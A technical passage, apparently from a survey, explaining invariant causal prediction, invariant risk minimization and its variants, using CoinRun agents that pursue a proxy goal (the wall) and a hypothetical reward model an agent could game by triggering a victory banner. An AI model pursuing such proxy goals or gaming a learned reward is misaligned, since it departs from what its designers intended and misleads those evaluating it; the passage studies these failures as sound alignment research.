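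The same difficulty arises outside ICP. In *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, Krueger (2021) wrote that a formal distinction between a system's alignment and its capabilities was still elusive. The distinction is clear for a system that takes a reward function as input and produces a policy. Its capability is how well the policy performs under that reward function, and its alignment is how well the reward function matches what the user wants. A CoinRun agent has no such input to inspect, so an observer has to infer both from behaviour. Krueger argues that behaviour in entirely new situations is useful evidence, because good performance on familiar data doesn't reveal how a system will generalize.

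### Whether only the goal stays the same

ICP doesn't allow interventions on the target, so when the target is the reward, the same rule must produce the reward in every environment. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues assume this explicitly. The assumption is easy to check in a game, where the rule is a line of code, but harder to check when the reward comes from people, who may apply different standards in different environments.

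When the target is behaviour, the methods assume that the agent makes its decisions in the same way everywhere. A trained network that has stopped learning satisfies this trivially, because the same input, including anything in its memory, always gives the same action probabilities. The complete input is therefore a stable predictor in every environment, but it contains the coin, the wall and everything else on the screen. ICP is informative only if a few features are enough to predict the behaviour, and they may not be, even in a network that never changes. For example, an agent might go to the coin when the background is green and to the wall when the background is blue. Unless the background is one of the candidates, ICP could reject every set of candidates, although the agent follows a definite rule.

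If the environments are different people, their goals will probably differ a little. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, allow for this by treating each expert's preferences as an intervention and looking for a reward function that holds across all of them.

Changes in skill can also make a constant goal look unstable. In the coin example, the agent completes 90 percent of the easy levels and 70 percent of the hard ones. If the researcher had included the failed runs, the relation between the wall's position and the endpoint would have differed between easy and hard levels. Every set of predictors would then have failed the invariance test, which would look as if the agent had lost its goal when it was only dying more often.

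Leaving out the failed runs solves this for an agent that always heads for the wall. If the agent sometimes goes for the coin, leaving them out could mislead, because the completed runs would over-represent whichever of the two is easier to reach. It is better to add the number of enemies to the candidate causes. ICP could then return both the wall and the number of enemies as causes of the endpoint, and the researcher would have to judge which of them is the goal.

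Beliefs are harder to deal with. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognize it elsewhere, and might competently go to the wrong position. You could describe such an agent as going for the wall, or as going for the coin with a false belief about where it is. Both descriptions predict the same endpoints in these levels, so ICP can't distinguish them. The difference could still matter to a designer deciding whether to work on how the agent recognizes coins or on what it pursues.

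### Causes of an action and reasons for it

Even if all these conditions hold, the direct causes of an action are usually not the agent's goal. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of a mistake about such causes. A neural network learns to drive by copying a human from images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Since a driver who has just braked is often still braking a moment later, the light is an excellent predictor of the driver's next action, and the network learns to brake only when the light is on. It does well on the recorded data but badly on the road, where a human no longer turns on the light by braking. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well.

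This is *causal confusion*, in which the network mistakes an effect of the driver's actions for a cause. Its telltale sign is that extra information makes the results worse. To reproduce it, de Haan and colleagues added the player's previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the network with this added input predicted the expert's moves more accurately on new recordings but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving simulation in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the human's actions better than one without it, but when driving went about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

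In principle, invariance could solve the problem of the light. If the data came from several fleets, some with many broken lights, the relation between the light and braking would vary while the relation between pedestrians and braking stayed the same. ICP could then reject the light. De Haan and colleagues use direct experiments instead. They train one network that can act on any subset of the input variables. To look for the right subset, they either ask the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or let the network act on different subsets and compare the rewards.

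These two kinds of experiment correspond to the two possible targets. Asking the expert reveals what the expert's behaviour depends on, while comparing rewards reveals which variables an agent should respond to to earn a high reward. The answers could differ if the expert were pursuing something other than the reward.

Suppose the method correctly finds that pedestrians cause the driver to brake. A pedestrian is a trigger for braking, not the driver's goal. Someone who cares about pedestrians will brake, but so will someone who only wants to avoid prosecution or a dented bumper. In a structural equation for the driver's next action, the inputs are things the driver perceives, and the goal is part of the rule that turns the sight of a pedestrian into braking. ICP assumes that this rule is the same in every environment, so a goal that satisfies the assumption never varies. Because ICP can only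 detect the influence of things that vary, it can't return the goal as one of the variables.

The coin example partly avoids this problem because its target is the end of a run rather than a single action. The outcome results from many individual responses to triggers, and it tends to follow whatever the goal is about. If the wall moves, the endpoint moves with it. However, each run provides only one observation, whereas a recording of single actions provides hundreds.

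But the result still needs interpretation, because ICP returns the wall rather than the goal of reaching it. It would return the same result for an agent trying to get as far as possible from its starting point. ICP also can't distinguish what an agent pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a step towards something else. Training can blur that distinction too. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, and the agents went on collecting keys they didn't need.

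### Whether the goal is among the candidates

ICP limits the risk of false parents only if the candidates include the true parents. Suppose the agent goes as far right as it can, and the only candidates are the coin and the wall. As long as the wall marks the right-hand end of the level, it will pass every test, and ICP will identify it as the cause. Ruling out the wall requires levels like the ones Langosco and colleagues built, in which the agent could go through it. ICP could have used runs from those levels, but only if someone had thought to include the right-hand limit as a candidate and a permeable wall as an environment.

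Another of their experiments shows that the goal an observer infers depends on how the candidates are described. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. If the only candidates were the positions of the gem and the line, an observer would conclude that the agent was after gems. More plausibly, it was after yellow things, since it had never seen a gem in training.

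The problem also arises for triggers. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard that makes a driver brake as a hidden variable that affects both the brake and the indicator light. If the recordings don't show the hazard, no set of recorded variables contains the true cause. *GABRIL* (2025) uses eye tracking to record where the human expert looks, and trains the network to rely more on those regions of the image. This could help a network attend to a traffic light instead of the dashboard, but it still identifies what the driver responds to, not what the driver is trying to achieve.

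An agent designer who already knows the right features can simply remove the others. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on CartPole with four genuine features and eight misleading ones. The misleading features predicted the best action in training but became random noise in the test. An agent given all 12 features came to rely partly on the misleading ones, which an agent given only the genuine four could not do. This confirms that knowing the right features is valuable, but the researchers had to supply that knowledge.

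Some evidence suggests that an algorithm can produce the candidates. Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary algorithm called ACE, which compared the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training with images from 50 levels where the coin had moved. Without any information about rewards in those levels, ACE produced two possible reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. An agent trained on the correct one got the coin in 71.70 percent of the test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. An agent that maximized the average of the two, which required no human choice, got it in 65.42 percent.

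This is encouraging, because nobody had to list "coin" and "right-hand end" in advance. But ACE needed images of levels where the coin wasn't at the right-hand end, and it was tested on only one game, for which the researchers already knew the answer. The algorithm is also proprietary, so it's hard for others to judge how well it would work elsewhere.

### When ordinary training is enough

Invariance adds little in the coin example, because ERM already favours the coin over the wall without environment labels. The reward is an exact function of touching the coin, so the rule "reward if the agent touched the coin" makes no errors. The rule "reward if the agent reached the wall" is wrong in 58 percent of the moved-coin runs, or about 19 percent of all runs when equal numbers of easy, hard and moved-coin runs are pooled. Even if only 1 percent of the runs had a moved coin, only the coin rule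 would have no errors.

The moved-coin levels would be enough on their own, because the coin and the wall vary independently there and an ordinary regression would give the wall no weight. Likewise, an observer studying behaviour can place the coin and the wall at random and see which one the endpoint follows. ICP is more useful when the environments arise naturally and nobody could randomize them.

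Arjovsky and colleagues make much the same point in an invented conversation, where a student says ERM is "specially useful in the realizable case", meaning when some available rule makes no errors. The best invariant rule then has zero error in every environment, so it makes sense to look for a rule with zero error in training. The student adds that this would take data from a great many environments. With only the easy and hard levels, for instance, the coin and the wall both predict with zero error, so neither ERM nor ICP gives a reason to prefer the coin.

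This argument concerns the best rule for predicting reward, and an agent in training may not find the corresponding policy. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze. Going to the corner was an imperfect way of getting the cheese, yet the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. But in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the reliance on location. Data that separate the goal from the proxy are always evidence against the proxy, but the amount an agent needs seems to vary a lot between tasks.

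Invariance helps more when the reward is noisy. Suppose the reward comes from human raters who misjudge a quarter of all runs at random, so it matches the coin only 75 percent of the time. The coin still predicts the reward better than the wall does, since the wall matches it in about 65 percent of the pooled runs. But a feature that carries information about the raters' mistakes can predict the reward better than the coin. For example, the game might display a victory banner after the rater's decision that matches the decision in 90 percent of the easy runs and 80 percent of the hard ones, or 85 percent overall. When the banner and the coin disagree, the most accurate rule is to follow the banner, and more data from the same mixture won't change this.

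However, the banner's relation to the reward differs between the easy and hard levels, while the coin matches the reward 75 percent of the time in both. An invariance test can therefore reject the banner, whereas ERM would rely on it. This could affect the agent's goal if developers used a model's predictions of the raters' decisions as the reward. If that model relied on the banner, an agent could earn reward by making the banner appear. Arjovsky and colleagues add the same kind of noise to their image experiment, where 25 percent of the labels are wrong.

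The noise can be in the observed variables instead of the reward. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues trained agents on a version of CartPole with extra variables that were copies of the genuine ones, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. They added a little noise to the genuine variables, which gave the agent an incentive to use the noiseless copies instead. Performance fell much less between training and test with their nonlinear method, which learns its features instead of selecting them with ICP, than with ordinary training on the pooled environments.

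Large models trained to predict recorded text or human ratings are in a similar position. They can't reach zero error because what people write, or how they rate an answer, depends partly on things the data don't record. Using anything correlated with those hidden factors reduces the average error, so training favors it. Suppose that raters on one website prefer long answers and raters on another don't. The use of length that best fits the pooled data depends on how many ratings come from each site, and it may be wrong for both. Adding ratings from the site where the model will be used doesn't fully solve this unless the model can tell the sites apart. And once a model acts on its predictions, its actions can break the correlations it learned, much as the network's driving did with the brake light.

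It isn't clear how serious this is in practice. Much text explains what causes what, and a model may learn causes from those explanations rather than from raw correlations. As models improve, they may also discard shallow correlations for the causal structure that explains them. Developers can then train a model on the results of its own actions, which should expose some of the remaining errors if the training includes situations where a mistaken goal earns a different reward from the intended one.

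## How invariant risk minimization learns stable features

ICP starts with a list of candidate variables, which is short in the coin game. Images come with no such list, only pixels, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that causal relationships hold between the things a camera captures, not between the pixels. The activations inside an agent's neural network pose the same problem, although the paper doesn't discuss them. If the network spreads "distance to the coin" over hundreds of activations, no single activation is the variable a researcher would want to test.

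A 28-by-28 image has 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets of pixels, which is too many to search, but a faster search wouldn't solve the problem because the right subset may not exist, even in a tiny problem. In the earlier example with a cause, a target and an effect, suppose the instruments record only the sum and the difference of the cause and the effect. Each recording alone is an unstable predictor of the target. A regression on both can reconstruct the effect, and will rely on it. The stable predictor is the average of the two recordings, which equals the cause, but no subset of the recordings is equivalent to that average.

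IRM therefore learns its features instead of selecting them. It splits a predictor into a representation, Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier, w, which turns the features into a prediction. (The paper uses "classifier" even when the target is a number.)

### One classifier for every environment

The risk Rᵉ(f) is the average error of a predictor f in environment e. A representation Φ *elicits an invariant predictor* if a single classifier w, applied to Φ, achieves the lowest possible error in every environment.

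For common measures of error, this is a condition on averages. Consider all the inputs for which Φ(X) has some value h. If the classifier predicts the number c for them, the average squared error is

(c − E[Y | Φ(X) = h])² + a term that doesn't depend on c

The best c is therefore the average of Y among those inputs. One classifier can be best in two environments if and only if this average is the same in both for every value of h that occurs in both. For logistic loss, a standard choice for yes-or-no labels, the best output is the log-odds of a "yes". Two environments have the same log-odds exactly when they have the same proportion of yeses, so E[Y | Φ(X)] must again match.

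Many representations can meet this condition. One that maps every input to zero meets it whenever Y has the same average everywhere, but it is useless for prediction. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate predictor among those that qualify:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower error than w.

Unlike ICP, IRM always returns a predictor, and it doesn't limit the probability that the predictor uses a non-cause. On the original CoinRun levels, where ICP would return nothing, IRM would return a predictor based on the coin, the wall or some blend, without indicating that the choice was arbitrary. This is an inference from IRM's objective, not an experimental result. For linear models, however, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that with enough sufficiently varied training environments, a predictor that is invariant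 across those environments is also invariant across all the environments their model allows.

### Stable averages with unstable noise

The three-variable example shows how IRM's condition differs from ICP's. The equations are:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The paper gives formulas for the coefficients, and the residual variances follow from the same equations.

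| Features used | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Residual variance, σ² = 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments. But ICP also requires the residuals to have the same distribution. The residuals from X₁ are the noise in Y, whose variance doubles, so ICP rejects X₁, the true parent. With unlimited data it rejects the other sets too and returns nothing. With a few hundred observations, the two sets that contain X₂ look almost stable, and if ICP accepted both, it would wrongly return X₂, an effect of Y, as a cause. This wouldn't contradict ICP's guarantee, which assumes that the noise in Y never changes.

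IRM accepts X₁ because it compares only averages, and the average of Y given X₁ equals X₁ in both environments. It rejects the other two options because their coefficients change, if only slightly.

Arjovsky and colleagues also explain why two other approaches fail here. Minimizing the error in the worst environment amounts to training on a reweighted mixture of the environments, and X₂ is the better predictor in any such mixture. A common strategy in domain adaptation forces the features to have the same distribution in every environment, which would rule out X₁ itself because its variance changes.

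"Invariant Risk Minimization" then tested larger versions of the example, with ten causes and ten effects. Some versions added a hidden confounder, and some scrambled the inputs so that each recorded variable mixed causes with effects. IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and ICP in every version. ICP tended to reject most of the variables, so it made small errors on the effects and large ones on the causes.

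### From IRM to IRMv1

The IRM objective is hard to optimize because it contains a second optimization problem for each environment. Each change to Φ requires finding the best classifier for every environment again. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical substitute, *IRMv1*, in four steps.

First, they replace the constraint with a penalty, weighted by λ, that measures how far w is from optimal in each environment. The method reduces to ERM when λ is zero.

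Second, "Invariant Risk Minimization" chooses a penalty. For linear classifiers and squared error, the penalty measures how badly w violates the equations that define the best classifier for each environment. This penalty is smooth, while the distance between w and the best classifier is not. Suppose Φ passes on X₁ unchanged and multiplies X₂ by a small number. The best classifier undoes this by multiplying by a large one, so the distance grows as Φ gets closer to discarding X₂, then drops to zero when X₂ disappears entirely. An optimizer following the slope of the distance would move away from the right answer, which is to discard X₂.

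Third, "Invariant Risk Minimization" fixes the classifier w. Otherwise the optimizer could shrink Φ towards zero and enlarge w to compensate, which would drive the penalty to zero without changing any prediction. Since Φ can absorb any rescaling, w can stay at one value, and the paper proves that the number 1 is enough in the linear case. Φ then produces the prediction by itself, and w is only a dummy multiplier.

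Fourth, they notice that the penalty can be written with a gradient, which extends it to other measures of error:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, 1 isn't the best classifier there.

In the three-variable example, the best rule for the pooled data that uses only X₂ multiplies it by about 0.968. This multiplier is slightly too large for the first environment and slightly too small for the second, and the gradients are about +0.62 and −0.62. They cancel when added, which is why ERM gives this multiplier. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding, so they can't cancel. The rule that predicts Y from X₁ has a gradient of zero in both environments.

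However, IRMv1's penalty only discourages reliance on the effect, X₂, which a constraint would forbid. The pooled regression on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of about 0.94. Solving IRMv1 for the same data (a calculation that isn't in the paper) gives about 0.46 when λ is 100 and about 0.12 when λ is 10,000. The penalty falls with roughly the fourth power of the coefficient, so it takes an enormous λ to remove the last bit of reliance on X₂, which adds very little to the penalty and still improves accuracy.

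The restriction to linear classifiers also loosens the full IRM condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the looser version can allow predictors that the full condition excludes.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is a 2019 experiment on a modified version of the MNIST digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each image 0 if the digit was between 0 and 4, and 1 if it was between 5 and 9. They then flipped 25 percent of the labels at random, so a model that identifies every digit correctly can predict the label only 75 percent of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green to match its label, but swapped the colour in 20 percent of images in one training environment, 10 percent in the other and 90 percent in the test environment.

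In training, colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, with an average accuracy of 85 percent, but its relationship to the label is unstable. About 80 percent of red images have label 1 in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, whereas shape matches the label 75 percent of the time in both. In the coin game, the victory banner that reflects the raters' decisions has the same statistics as colour, and the coin has the same statistics as shape.

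| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (using IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

ERM did far worse than guessing in the test environment because it relied mostly on colour. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was within about 6 points of that of a model trained without colour information. IRM wasn't given information about which feature to ignore, and it had just two training environments, whose colour statistics differed by only 10 points. Its predictions weren't perfectly invariant, though, particularly when the model was very confident.

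Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so there are no digits to recognize. With unlimited data, IRM and its linear version both find the rule that uses shape alone. ERM is wrong 90 percent of the time in the test environment, and its squared error there is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for IRM and 0.5 for always predicting zero. In this task at least, the IRM objective favours the right rule, and the remaining difficulty is getting a neural network to find it.

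### Choosing the settings

Training with IRMv1 requires choosing a value for λ, when to switch the penalty on and when to stop. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a related method, lists the values behind the original result, including a λ of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 steps before the penalty takes full effect. These values came from a random search over 50 trials. According to Kamath and colleagues, the search picked the settings with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, which favoured IRMv1 over ERM.

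So the choice of model depended partly on the test environment. Other work on this task did the same. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) notes that the task by design assumes access to the test environment for tuning, for all the methods the paper compares.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, became prominent critics of the practice. Their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that a method for handling unknown environments is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without seeing those environments. They reran Colored MNIST with different selection rules. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, IRM scored 10.1 percent in the reversed-colour environment and ERM 10.0 percent. When they chose settings by accuracy in the test environment, IRM scored 65.2 percent and ERM 30.0 percent.

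The first rule fails because it discards the models that IRM is meant to produce. On held-out training images, a model that follows colour is right about 85 percent of the time, while one that follows shape is right at most 75 percent. Holding out a whole training environment doesn't help much either, because there are only two, and training on the one that remains allows no comparison between environments.

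*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) cautions that these experiments used batches of fewer than 512 images, compared with 25,000 in the original, which makes invariance harder to learn. The smaller batches may explain some differences between the two papers, but not the gap between 10.1 and 65.2 percent, since both figures come from the same set-up.

Results are just as sensitive to when the penalty is applied. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine methods of this kind on Colored MNIST, including IRMv1. All nine failed when they started from random weights, at every penalty strength tried. Training with ERM first helped, but too much of it could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. The researchers also started networks from the correct solution, which ignored colour, and applied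 the largest penalty in their range. Training still moved the networks towards relying on colour. The researchers suggest that the penalty may be too weak, or that it may permit other solutions. The first explanation fits the three-variable example, where some reliance on the effect remains even when λ is very large.

To tune IRMv1 on CoinRun the way the original experiment did, a trainer trying to instil a goal would need to score agents on levels where the coin has moved. But a trainer with such levels and a correct reward could train on them directly, which weakened the proxy in CoinRun even without IRM. IRM would be most useful to a trainer without such levels, who has no reliable way to choose its settings.

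### Two ways to change the objective

*Risk extrapolation* keeps the idea of a penalty but applies it to the errors themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a version called V-REx:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

Here m is the number of training environments, and β sets the strength of the penalty for unequal errors across them. On Colored MNIST, a rule that uses colour is wrong 20 percent of the time in one environment and 10 percent in the other, while a rule that uses shape is wrong 25 percent of the time in both. A large β therefore favours shape, even though its error is higher in both environments. With IRM's original settings, V-REx reached 68.7 percent accuracy in the test environment. The paper strikes through this figure to show that the settings were tuned on the test set.

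V-REx fails when the target is noisier in some environments than in others. In the three-variable example, predicting Y from its cause, X₁, gives errors of 10 and 20, and V-REx penalizes the difference heavily. Predicting that Y equals its effect, X₂, gives an error of 1 in both environments, so V-REx selects that rule instead. Krueger and colleagues derive the same failure for a general version of the example and confirm it in simulations. If human raters supplied the reward and were less consistent on some levels than others, V-REx could fail in this way, but IRM's condition would still hold if the average ratings were stable. However, V-REx did better than both IRM and ERM in two simulated robot-control tasks with misleading features added to the observations. The researchers had tuned the settings on a third task, so the result doesn't come from tuning on these two.

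*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) drops the penalty and returns to the original constraint. It gives each environment its own classifier and uses the average of all the classifiers to make predictions. Training adjusts one classifier at a time to reduce the average's error on that classifier's environment. The process is at a Nash equilibrium when no environment's error can be reduced by changing only its own classifier. Since changing any one classifier enough can move the average anywhere, the average must then be optimal for every environment, which is IRM's definition of an invariant predictor. The proof requires only that adding or rescaling classifiers in the allowed family always gives another member of the family, so the classifiers don't have to be linear.

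No known procedure is guaranteed to reach the equilibrium in games of this type. On Colored MNIST, a version with a fixed representation scored 59.9 percent in the test environment and one with a learned representation scored 49.1 percent. IRM scored 62.8 percent, but its results varied much more between runs. The game's accuracy also swings up and down during training, as one environment pushes the average towards colour and the other pushes it back. Ahuja and colleagues stop at a low point, when training accuracy drops below a threshold they set by looking at the plot. This works because they know that the model relies on colour when its accuracy is higher.

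*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) tests the sum of the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties and proposes an optimizer that adjusts the penalty weights during training, which reduces the need to guess λ. In its Colored MNIST experiments, the paper still chooses the final model by accuracy on data that follow the test distribution.

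## How many environments are needed, and what happens with fewer

On Colored MNIST, IRM had only two training environments, but the theorem that justifies the method usually requires more. It assumes that the target is a linear function of some hidden stable features plus noise, and that the recorded inputs are a linear mixture of these features and some unstable ones. For invariance in training to carry over to new environments, Arjovsky and colleagues require the training environments to be in "linear general position", and there must be more than

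d − r + d/r

of them. Here d is the number of recorded inputs and r is the rank of the representation, meaning how many independent features it keeps. With four inputs, a representation that keeps one feature needs at least eight environments, one that keeps two needs five, and one that keeps three needs three.

The count arises because a linear predictor is invariant only if it satisfies one equation per environment, and each new equation normally removes one degree of freedom from the set of predictors that qualify. General position means, roughly, that none of the equations is redundant. Two random halves of one data set fail this requirement because they follow the same distribution and so give the same equation. Splitting the data on a variable makes the halves differ, but it can also destroy the stable relation, for instance when the target influences that variable.

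Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and say two environments are often enough in practice. In their simulations with ten causes and ten effects, the formula gives 12 for a representation that keeps all ten causes, so the theorem would require at least 13 environments. IRM used only three and still estimated the coefficients more accurately than the methods it was compared with. They suspect that in such tasks no representation can give the same average target in two different environments unless it captures the stable features. They don't show how to recognize these tasks in advance.

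### A threshold for linear features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out two gaps in this theory. Nothing in the IRM objective ties its solution to a particular rank, and the theorem doesn't establish what happens when there are too few environments. They fill both gaps for a simple model of classification, in which a label y is +1 or −1 with fixed probabilities and the features depend on it:

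z_c = y·μ_c + noise with variance σ_c²
z_e = y·μ_e + noise with variance σ_e²

The mean and variance of the stable features, z_c, are the same in every environment, while those of the d_e unstable features, z_e, depend on the environment. The learner receives a mixture of the two, from which it could in principle recover both. It has unlimited data from each of E environments, so any failure comes from having too few environments rather than too few examples.

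If the mixture is linear and E is greater than d_e, the best solution to the IRM objective uses only the stable features, barring coincidences among the means and variances. If E is d_e or less and the means are linearly independent, the best solution also uses unstable features, because some combination of them satisfies IRM's constraint and lowers the error when added to the stable features.

For example, suppose that the two labels are equally common, all variances are 1, and there is one stable feature with a mean of 1. There are also two unstable features, z₁ and z₂, with means (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. These means add up to 3 in both environments, so the blend (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has a mean of 3/√2, or about 2.12, in both. Its variance is also 1 in both. The best classifier for the blend is therefore the same in both environments, and IRM does not rule it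 out.

In a new environment with means (−2, −1), the blend has a mean of −2.12, so it points to the wrong label. The example's numbers don't come from the paper, but the accuracies below follow from the model.

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy with means (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Blend | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Stable feature and blend | 99.0% | 6.8% |

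All three rules satisfy the constraint, so IRM chooses the one that is most accurate on the training data, which is right only 6.8 percent of the time in the new environment. ERM, which lacks the constraint, would choose the same rule, because the two training environments mirror each other and so the pooled data favour equal weights on z₁ and z₂.

Adding a third training environment with means (3, 1) rules out the blend. The blend's mean there is 2.83, so the best classifier would give it a third more weight than in the other two environments. No other blend of z₁ and z₂ works either. A blend has the same mean in the first two environments only if it weights the two features equally, and the same mean in the first and third only if it ignores z₁. Only a blend with no weight on either feature meets both conditions, so IRM is left with the stable feature.

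Something similar could happen with proxy goals, though this is an analogy. In one family of game levels, reaching the wall might be a strong sign of reward and a change of scenery a weak one, and in another the reverse. Each cue's link to reward would vary between families, but a blend of the two cues could predict reward as stably as touching the coin does.

The blend in the example beats the stable feature even by itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever E is at most d_e and the means are linearly independent. Some predictor that uses only unstable features then satisfies IRM's constraint, and it makes fewer errors than the right predictor in every training environment that meets two conditions. Write s_e for the strength of the best unstable blend (its mean divided by its standard deviation), s_c for the strength of the stable features, and η for the probability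 of the label +1. The conditions are:

- s_e > s_c
- 2·s_e·s_c ≥ |log(η/(1 − η))|

The example easily meets both conditions, since 2.12 is greater than 1 and the logarithm is zero when the labels are equally common. The second condition would still hold if 90 percent of the labels were the same. The first is easier to meet when there are far fewer environments than unstable features, because there are more blends to choose from. In the paper's simulations, the first condition typically held until the number of environments approached the number of unstable features minus the number of stable ones.

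The threshold also showed up when Rosenfeld and colleagues trained IRM on data from the model. The data had three stable features, which allowed 71.9 percent accuracy, and six unstable ones, which allowed 99.8 percent as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM generally performed much like ERM and failed badly when the researchers reversed the unstable features' relation to the label, though it occasionally succeeded with exactly six. With more than six, it came close to the right predictor. The researchers had to tune the penalty and the learning rate carefully because training often collapsed to the ERM solution.

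### Methods that need fewer environments

The threshold applies to IRM and similar objectives, but a method that uses more of the information in the data can need far fewer environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) uses the covariance of the inputs among examples with the same label. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, this covariance has one part that is the same in every environment and another, due to the unstable features, that grows with σ_e². Subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from another's cancels the shared part and reveals the directions in which the unstable features lie, so two environments are enough however many unstable features there are.

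This works only if σ_e² differs between the two environments. In the example above, every variance is 1, so the subtraction would leave nothing. Wang and colleagues also have a version that compares means instead, which needs d_e + 1 environments, as IRM does. With k possible labels instead of two, the number of environments can fall to about d_e/k + 1, because each environment then supplies k different means.

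In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) let the unstable features vary in more complicated ways and prove that ERM and IRM can still fail when E is at most d_e. In one such case, any linear classifier that is accurate enough in all the training environments does no better than chance once the unstable relations reverse. They mention a simple method that would need only a constant number of environments, but call it extremely brittle because it depends so heavily on the model.

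Their preferred algorithm works in rounds, each with a fresh group of environments. In each round, it finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match across the group, and discards the rest. An unstable combination may match by coincidence in one group but is unlikely to match again in the next. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d_e, so increasing the number of unstable features from a thousand to a million would roughly double it.

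The trade-off is a stronger assumption. For a given label, the stable features must have the same distribution in every environment, whereas IRM requires only that they predict the label in the same way. The cause in the earlier three-variable example would fail the stronger requirement.

### Nonlinear features

Counting equations doesn't work for the nonlinear features that a neural network can learn. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each environment removes a degree of freedom here too, but they couldn't find a suitable version of general position and prove that it usually holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this intuition can be wrong by constructing a predictor that behaves well almost everywhere in training and badly elsewhere.

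For each training environment, the construction draws a ball around the typical values of the unstable features, large enough to contain nearly all the examples. Inside these balls, the representation keeps only the stable features, so the predictor is identical to the right one. Outside them, the representation keeps all the features, and the predictor uses ERM's rule.

The fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

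p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

where ε is a number greater than 1 that sets the size of the balls. With 100 unstable features and ε = 2, this is less than four in a million. IRMv1's penalty shrinks with the square of p, so it would barely register the difference. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that telling the two predictors apart from samples would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with d_e.

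In a new environment whose unstable features lie far from all the balls, the predictor follows ERM's rule on almost every example. Its error rate can exceed 97 percent if ERM's rule works reasonably well in each training environment and the new environment reverses the unstable relations strongly enough. Training environments that nearly covered the whole range of the unstable features would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ERM would then do just as well as IRM.

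The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that a network would learn it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that it would often score better than the right predictor on the IRMv1 objective, because it makes fewer errors outside the balls and incurs almost no penalty. But a rule that switches at the edge of the training data may be hard for a network to learn. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorize them.

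The analogous failure for a learned goal would be an agent that goes for the coin in every level resembling its training levels and runs to the right in all others. An observer who tested it only on such familiar levels would conclude that it had the intended goal. This is only an analogy, because the theorem is about classifiers with normally distributed features, not agents. Friedl and colleagues' lemma already allows for such an agent when the training environments are ambiguous between two goals, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' result suggests that an invariance penalty might not rule it out.

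### When two environments are enough

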